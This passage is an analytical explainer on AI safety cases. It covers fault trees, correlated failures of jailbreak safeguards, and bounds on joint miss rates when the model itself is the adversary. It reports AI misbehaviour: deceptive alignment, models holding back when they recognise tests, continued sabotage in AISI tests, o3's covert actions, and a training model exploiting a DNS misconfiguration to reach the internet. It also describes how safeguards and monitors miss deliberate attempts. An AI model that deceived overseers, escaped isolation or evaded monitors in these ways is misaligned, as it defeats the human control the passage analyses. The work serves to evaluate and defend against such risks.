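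Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that earlier work often treated as one: whether the same harmful behaviours get past each safeguard when the attacker tailors the attack to each one, whether two safeguards fail on the same input, and what gets through when all the safeguards work together. The fault tree's joint miss rate depends on the answer to the third question, and the answers to the first two do not determine it.

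Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests succeeded. The experiment gave no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness, beyond some requests being easier to get through than others. Leaving out the strongest safeguard, the correlations between pairs were between 0.49 and 0.65, where 1 would mean that the same requests got past both and 0 that there was no relation. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack several times with no safeguards, and the correlation between two of these runs averaged 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

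Some requests were much easier to get past the model than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's statistical model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed took this into account, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71 per cent of it. On a second model that refuses harmful requests more readily, difficulty explained only 34 per cent. For pairs of AI judges, Yang estimated that difficulty explained 32 to 62 per cent, depending on how the difficulty of an action was measured and what counted as a miss.

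When two safeguards fail together, the analyst must use their full joint miss rate in the fault tree, even if the cause is that the model gives in easily to certain requests. That cause does matter for choosing a remedy, since the developer may gain more by changing the model than by swapping one safeguard for another.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts. Two had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven passed on the model's own answer to at least 770 prompts. In such cases, the correlation shows only that the safeguards are doing little or nothing, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts.

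They then attacked the safeguards together. Without the strongest one, the other six let through 57.3 per cent of the attempts. The results of the separate attacks had predicted 47.3 per cent, the share of requests that got past each of the six. The best single safeguard let through 64.7 per cent.

Multiplying the six separate rates would have given about 14 per cent, a quarter of the true figure. Part of that error comes from the model's own refusals, which stopped about a quarter of the attempts even without safeguards. Each separate rate includes those refusals, so multiplying the rates counts them six times.

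Chance probably explains much of the difference between 47.3 and 57.3 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar gap for a pair of safeguards that blocked almost nothing, which together let through 72 per cent against a prediction of 65. An attack that works three times in four will sometimes fail in one of two separate runs, and a prediction that requires success in both counts that request as stopped. The direction of the error still matters to an analyst, because in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, testing the safeguards separately understated how much got through. On the second model, the six safeguards let through 6.3 per cent against a prediction of 1.3 per cent.

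Adding the strongest safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, reduced the combined miss rate of all seven safeguards to 2.3 per cent. That model alone missed 3.0 per cent, and the difference is too small to show that the other six added anything. The model missed 19 per cent against a second kind of attack that used a thirtieth of the search effort. A miss rate measured against one attacker may therefore be several times too low for another.

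All seven safeguards together also refused 83 per cent of harmless prompts in one set and 398 of 400 in another. Taken separately, they would have refused 60 and 90 per cent respectively. A company could hardly deploy a system that refuses so much, so the stack's low miss rate is weak evidence of what a usable system would achieve.

The two studies differ on whether dissimilar safeguards help, partly because the safeguards they tested were not equally effective. Yang's rules stopped most harmful actions in two of the three collections, while several of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards stopped nothing the attacker sent, so combining those could not help. The presence of an attacker also matters. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that joint failure on ordinary cases poorly predicted joint failure under attack, with rank correlations of 0.135 in one experiment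 and −0.113 in another.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Measurements like these cover safeguards that developers already use. For techniques that aim to make a model want the right things, the best available comparison is theoretical. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai examine the conditions under which each of seven techniques has a non-negligible chance of failing.

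Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, another AI model, or a supervisor less capable than the model. In AI debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker models and trains a stronger one on the results.

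The first conditions are that developers are unwilling to pay for safety and that capability gains are extreme or sudden. Deceptive alignment means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims. Collusion means that AI systems cooperate against their overseers. Emergent misalignment means that bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to other tasks. The last two conditions are that judging work is no easier than doing it, and that a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai mark the technique as prone to fail under that condition.

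| Technique | Cost | Capability gains | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weaker supervisor | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
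| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three feedback techniques fail under nearly the same conditions, so combining them adds little protection against these threats. Dung and Mai suggest pairing debate with representation engineering instead because, except for bad generalisation, each is marked as safe where the other is not.

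Dung and Mai's table disagrees with their text about iterated amplification. The table marks it as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but the text says that models trained this way could reach superhuman ability and may be prone to both. The discussion also exempts only debate and Scientist AI from deceptive alignment. If the text is right, deceptive alignment threatens five of the seven techniques, not four, and iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. That is more than representation engineering has, which weakens Dung and Mai's case that iterated amplification is one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes. The text also calls capability gains a failure mode for Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". Neither correction affects the suggestion to combine debate with representation engineering.

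These entries are reasoned judgements. Two techniques with a "yes" in the same column might still fail in different models or at different times, so an analyst cannot derive a β from a column. The techniques mostly affect event $A$ in the fault tree, the model's attempt at a harmful action, because Dung and Mai leave monitoring and other controls out of their analysis. The deceptive alignment column is the most worrying for that event, because this one condition might defeat most of the techniques meant to make an attempt unlikely. It would also produce the model most likely to evade the safeguards.

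### An experiment with the model as the adversary

A safety case has to consider the monitored model itself as the adversary, and none of these studies tests that. The actions in Yang's study came from fixed collections, and the attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study was a separate program.

A developer could largely settle whether its safeguards fail together by extending tests like SHADE-Arena, in which a model is instructed to attempt harmful side tasks. It would test the model it plans to release against all the safeguards that model would face in use. The developer should run every safeguard on every attempt, even after another has blocked it, because otherwise it would not have results from all the safeguards on the same attempts. It could tell the model nothing about the safeguards in some runs, part of how they work in others, and everything in the rest.

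Comparing these runs would separate two explanations for why safeguards fail together. If they miss the same attempts even when the model knows nothing about the safeguards, those attempts are probably hard for all of them to catch, and adding a different kind of safeguard may help. If joint misses increase only as the model learns more about the safeguards, keeping that information from the model should help.

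As with the simulated thefts, the developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no joint misses to show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.001.

The developer would also have to repeat the attempts with the safeguards actually blocking, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that safeguards can behave differently together than when measured individually. First attempts should be counted separately, because a model that learns from being blocked may do much better on its tenth attempt, but a developer who withdraws the model after one blocked attempt would never face the tenth.

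The experiment's main weakness is still that a misaligned model might recognize the evaluation and hold back, which would make the measured joint miss rate too low. The developer could check for this by having other models and human experts attempt the same tasks. If they got past the safeguards more often than a more capable model did, the developer would have reason to suspect that the more capable model was holding back.

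In one part of Yang's study, Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised far more false alarms. In 50 of 112 batches, the service also answered with an older version of Opus than Yang had requested, usually without any other sign of the change. Despite these differences, pairs of AI judges continued to miss the same actions, and there was still little connection between the rules' misses and the judges'. Findings about which safeguards fail together may therefore hold from one model version to the next, at least for ordinary actions, but developers should measure miss rates again for each version.

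## A revised fault tree for an AI safety case

The first tree for the company's AI model had one minimal cut set and a joint miss rate of 0.001. An analyst can rebuild it to support a claim even if the model is working against the safeguards. The revised tree below combines the repairs described so far. It is an illustration with invented probabilities, not a published method.

### Two branches

The analyst starts by replacing the basic event $A$, the attempt, with two events. $E$ is an ordinary error that would cause harm, and $D$ is a deliberate attempt. All three safeguards must still miss in either case, but a safeguard may miss deliberate attempts far more often than errors, so its misses need separate symbols:

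$$T = E\cdot F_1\cdot F_2\cdot F_3 + D\cdot G_1\cdot G_2\cdot G_3.$$

If the analyst used the same symbols in both branches, the tree would reduce to $(E + D)\cdot F_1\cdot F_2\cdot F_3$, and each miss rate would again be an average over errors and attacks. Some attempts are hard to classify, such as those caused by instructions that an outsider planted in material the model reads. These belong under $D$ because the outsider can tailor the instructions to get past the safeguards.

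In the error branch, the analyst can treat the safeguards as an engineer treats pumps, using miss rates measured on representative errors and a β for shared weaknesses. With miss rates of 0.1 and the generic nuclear β of 0.02, the joint miss rate is 0.0029. If the model makes a harmful error in one of every thousand operations, this branch causes the top event about three times per million operations.

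The miss rates still need checking against real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. Errors can be corrected in this way because they occur whether or not anyone is watching.

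In the deliberate branch, the analyst assumes the attempt occurs, as sabotage analysts do for acts within the design basis threat. The branch then gives the chance that a deliberate attempt takes effect, without requiring an estimate of the model's intentions. The analyst should not add this result to the other branch's, because this one is a rate per attempt and the other is a rate per operation.

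### What the model can influence

For each safeguard in the deliberate branch, the analyst lists what the model could influence: the safeguard's inputs, the people or systems that operate it, and the tests used to estimate its miss rate.

| Safeguard | Inputs | Operators | Tests behind the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The model's behaviour under test | Evaluators and any AI agents that help them | The same tests, which the model may recognise |
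| Monitor | The model's actions and written reasoning | An AI model, and staff who review its alarms | Attacks by models that may hold back |
| Access restriction | Credentials issued on a server the model cannot reach | Administrators who take no requests from the model | Attacks by human specialists and other models |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial draft of a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The agent would write tests, comments and descriptions of its own changes, and reviewers might later treat any of these as evidence that the code is safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore give such material no weight unless someone has checked it independently. They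 count a verification tool as a separate safeguard only if the agent did not help build it, because tools the agent had worked on could share blind spots.

Operators are easy to overlook. When Barrett and colleagues compared their draft with British guidance on human insiders, they noticed that the draft ignored the agent's possible influence over employees. In the running example, such influence could let the model affect the access restriction.

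The operators may also be AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If one model ran both the monitor and the access restriction, the analyst would have to list it in the fault tree as an operator of both.

Training can also lead a model to change a safeguard's inputs without intending to. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read that reasoning.

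Developers can remove some of these points of influence. OpenAI suggests storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can edit afterwards. It has also built a stop control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so that each research task does not need its own, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

In the running example, testing and monitoring share a point of influence, since both depend on behavior the model controls. The analyst merges them into one safeguard, $M$, with a miss rate of 0.9 against deliberate attempts. Merging loses nothing here, because a released misaligned model has already got past testing. Testing still makes such a release less likely.

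The access restriction, $R$, keeps its miss rate of 0.1 because the model cannot affect it. Suppose each credential should expire when a task ends, but one in ten does not. Suppose also that the model cannot extend a credential or tell which ones still work without trying them. If it could tell, it would wait for a working one, and the miss rate on its attempts would be 1. So the analyst needs evidence that the model can neither cause nor predict the misses.

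### A bound that does not need independence

The deliberate branch now has two safeguards, and the analyst does not know how their misses are related. However, every attempt that gets past both must get past the access restriction, so

$$P(M \text{ and } R) \le \min\big(P(M),\,P(R)\big) = \min(0.9,\ 0.1) = 0.1.$$

The joint miss rate can never exceed the smallest individual miss rate, however the safeguards depend on one another. Here that bound is 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 in the first tree. Assuming independence would lower it only to 0.09, so the assumption is not worth defending in this case.

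When the model can influence all three safeguards and each misses 90 per cent of its attempts, the joint miss rate is 72.9 per cent if the misses are independent. Without that assumption, it lies between 70 and 90 per cent. It cannot be lower than 70 per cent because each safeguard stops 10 per cent of the attempts, so together they stop at most 30 per cent.

For the bound to hold, the miss rates must come from the kind of attempt that the model would make. An average over many kinds is not enough, because the model can choose the kind that suits it. Let $q_i(a)$ be the rate at which safeguard $i$ misses attempts of kind $a$. The success rate of the model's best choice then satisfies

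$$\max_a P(\text{all miss} \mid a) \;\le\; \max_a \min_i q_i(a) \;\le\; \min_i \max_a q_i(a).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest of the safeguards' worst miss rates. The middle expression is calculated by finding the lowest miss rate for each kind of attempt, then taking the highest of those rates. The previous section described two safeguards of different kinds, one of which missed 2 per cent of obvious actions and 18 per cent of subtle ones, while the other did the reverse. For these, the right-hand side is 18 per cent, but the middle expression is only 2 per cent, because for either kind of action, one safeguard misses 2 per cent. A developer who records which kinds of action each safeguard misses can therefore claim a much lower bound without assuming independence. The claim fails if there is a kind of action that nobody tested and both safeguards usually miss.

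A modest bound requires few tests. If a safeguard stops 29 independent attempts out of 29, its miss rate on such attempts is below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 with the same confidence requires stopping 299 out of 299.

The developer can also use the bound to see which improvements matter. If it cuts the restriction's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound falls tenfold. If it improves the monitor so that it misses half of deliberate attempts instead of 90 per cent, the bound stays at 0.1, unless joint tests show that the monitor catches attempts that the restriction misses.

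All these figures are for one attempt. If the model can make ten attempts before anyone stops it, each with a 0.1 probability of success, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Without independence, the upper bound on that probability is $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, so the analysis no longer guarantees any protection. The analyst therefore has to include the developer's response time, which limits the number of attempts.

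OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, according to Help Net Security, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家 reports that the stop control takes up to 35 seconds to halt a model's output. Many copies of a model could make a large number of attempts in an hour. Barrett and colleagues reduce this problem by having RobotCorp check the agent's code before it enters the product, so most of the harm cannot happen before the check.

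### How strong an adversary to assume

The bound of 0.1 assumes the model is hostile but cannot reach the access restriction. Other assumptions about the adversary give very different figures for the same safeguards.

| Assumed adversary | Joint miss rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Does not adapt | 0.001 if misses are independent, 0.003 if β is 0.02 |
| Hostile, and can influence testing and monitoring | At most 0.1 |
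| Hostile, and can influence all three safeguards | Between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Hostile, and can also tell when all three will miss | 1 |

Some would say that the only safe approach is to assume the worst case. A clean record does not show whether a model is harmless or waiting for a chance to cause harm, and models become more capable while a safety case is in force. Developers can also be wrong about what a model can reach. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An analyst drawing OpenAI's fault tree in August would probably have listed the network barrier among the things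 the model could not affect.

The objection to assuming the worst case is that it makes every safety case fail. If the analyst puts no limit on the adversary, every safeguard has a miss rate of 1, so a careful developer looks no better than a careless one. Assuming the worst case also means ignoring evidence about what models can do and tend to do, such as how rarely Claude Opus 5 continued apparent sabotage in AISI's tests.

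In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in its risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They recommend the principle from British safety engineering that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may then stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. AI safeguards already take noticeable computing and time. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers, and Help Net Security reports that stricter security has delayed the company's research.

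"Worst case" combines assumptions about the adversary's aims, skill and reach, and the evidence for limiting each varies greatly in quality. Aims are the hardest to establish, and the deliberate branch already doesn't rely on evidence about them. Reach is the easiest, because engineers can inspect permissions and enforce limits with technical controls, though the DNS incident shows that they make mistakes. Skill is in between, because testers can measure it but a model may hide it.

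A sensible compromise is to assume that the model has hostile aims and more skill than tests have shown, and to count limits on what it can reach only if a mechanism enforces them. This applies robust optimisation to the inputs that nobody can measure well. A safety case built on these assumptions can still fail, but it would fail because of inadequate safeguards.

The developer can then bring evidence about the model's aims back in as a separate factor. If a regulator allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of harm over a deployment, and a deliberate attempt succeeds with probability at most 0.1, the developer has to argue that the chance of such an attempt is below 1 in 4,000. Readers can see how much the case depends on that argument, and a sceptical reader can substitute a different number.

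### What recent safety cases assume

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists inability and control among four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. Google DeepMind later made an inability argument for Gemini 2.5, claiming that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims.

Barrett and colleagues wanted to reuse this argument for RobotCorp but found that it relied on Google's oversight of the model. They concluded that it was really a control argument, and a company that buys the model does not get Google's oversight. They also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models. The next version of the RobotCorp case will leave this argument out.

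Of the recent examples, RobotCorp's adversary is closest to the compromise above. Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent is misaligned, writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes, but cannot write to the systems that verify its code.

The draft's weak point is its arithmetic. Barrett and colleagues require the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. They acknowledge that they have not derived this target. They allot half of it to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter, 1 in 40,000, to scheming. The agent could scheme through the product's code or through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances, but the draft allots the full 1 in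 40,000 to product code and leaves nothing for RobotCorp's systems.

Without the inability argument, two safeguards have to meet the target together: checks on the code, and physical limits on the robot that software cannot override. If their misses are independent, each can miss up to one harmful change in 200, and about 600 attempts without a miss would support that rate for each safeguard. If nothing is known about their dependence, one of them has to meet the target alone, which would take about 120,000 attempts without a miss to support. Both calculations assume that the agent makes only one attempt in three months, which favours the safety case.

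Barrett and colleagues say that the checks on the code suffice only if no two of them fail for the same reason, and they list this as an open and serious doubt. Most of their evidence is still "to be gathered". They therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the controls and tests that deployment would need.

Feakins and colleagues treat scheming more as engineers treat other hazards. They criticise AI researchers for writing safety cases about a finished model, when a safety case should follow a system from its design to its retirement. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. The analyst's list of influences supports this view, since it covers who built the tools and how the company trained the model.

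Their example covers two hazards, deceptive alignment and the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer first tries to eliminate a hazard and then reduces the risk, after which someone decides whether to accept what is left. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer may accept the remainder as residual risk.

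This is reasonable for ordinary errors. The remaining 1 per cent is harder to accept for deliberate attempts, because it is a rate of scheming measured in tests, and o3's covert actions nearly doubled when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested. Even at 1 per cent, a model would attempt harm 10,000 times in a million suitable situations. The developer still needs the deliberate branch to find out how many of those attempts would succeed.

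Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate and that combining them faces practical obstacles. The revised tree needs both, because its error branch is a safety argument and its deliberate branch is a security argument.

OpenAI changes its assumption about the adversary as a model moves towards release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

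The guidelines contain more decision rules than probabilities. Developers should set thresholds that block a training run when the model recognises tests too often. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should have a veto. These rules apply only to training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, covers the later stages too. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which tests the isolation against an adversary as skilled as the best current models, provided that they do their best. After release, when the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls across the whole system. By then it has more evidence of how the model behaves, but a misaligned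 model that recognises tests would have supplied misleading evidence, and its wider access would give it more to attack.

OpenAI also tested its monitoring against an adversary that could not adapt. It replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards in place. Business Today reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. With this monitoring, OpenAI would probably have caught that attack, but agents that knew about the monitoring might have acted differently.

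A more recent proposal from OpenAI would limit the adversary itself. According to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's leaders want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the test would be how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The company would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become a more skilled adversary without reaching the next level.

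Anthropic gives its assessments in words. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations", so the rating depended partly on safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated as very low, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger thezvi quotes the resulting rating in *Claude Opus 5* as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

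A comparison can support a limit on skill, since a model that is less capable in every relevant respect should be a weaker adversary. It is much weaker evidence about aims. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 continued apparent sabotage about a hundred times as often as Opus 5, although the same company made both. The phrase "very low" also leaves the size of the risk open. If it means a 1 in 100 probability that the model makes a deliberate attempt, the bound of 0.1 puts the chance of harm at up to 1 in 1,000. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000.

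The table shows what kind of support each assessment has.

| Assessment | Frequencies | Limits on skill or reach | Judgement about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobotCorp, by Barrett and colleagues | Share of planted attacks that the checks catch, not yet measured | The agent cannot write to the verification systems | None needed, since the agent counts as misaligned |
| Deceptive alignment, by Feakins and colleagues | Rate of scheming in tests | Guardrails, and limits on who can use the model | The developer accepts the remaining risk |
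| Training and release, by OpenAI | Time to detect a replayed attack | Isolation, tested with its strongest models | Growing reliance on alignment after release |
| Claude Opus 5, by Anthropic | 2 of 1,482 runs continued sabotage | No more capable overall than Fable 5 | No new concerning alignment properties |

Only the RobotCorp case would stand unchanged if the model turned out to be hostile, but it does not yet have the evidence it needs. Anthropic and OpenAI have evidence about real models, but they would have to revise their assessments because each assessment relies partly on the model behaving well in tests.

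Frequencies and limits on skill also go out of date. Barrett and colleagues tie their claim to one version of the model, its supporting software and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp repeats the tests. Anthropic published its assessments of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 eight weeks apart, so a company that always used the newest model would have to repeat the tests well before RobotCorp's three months ended.
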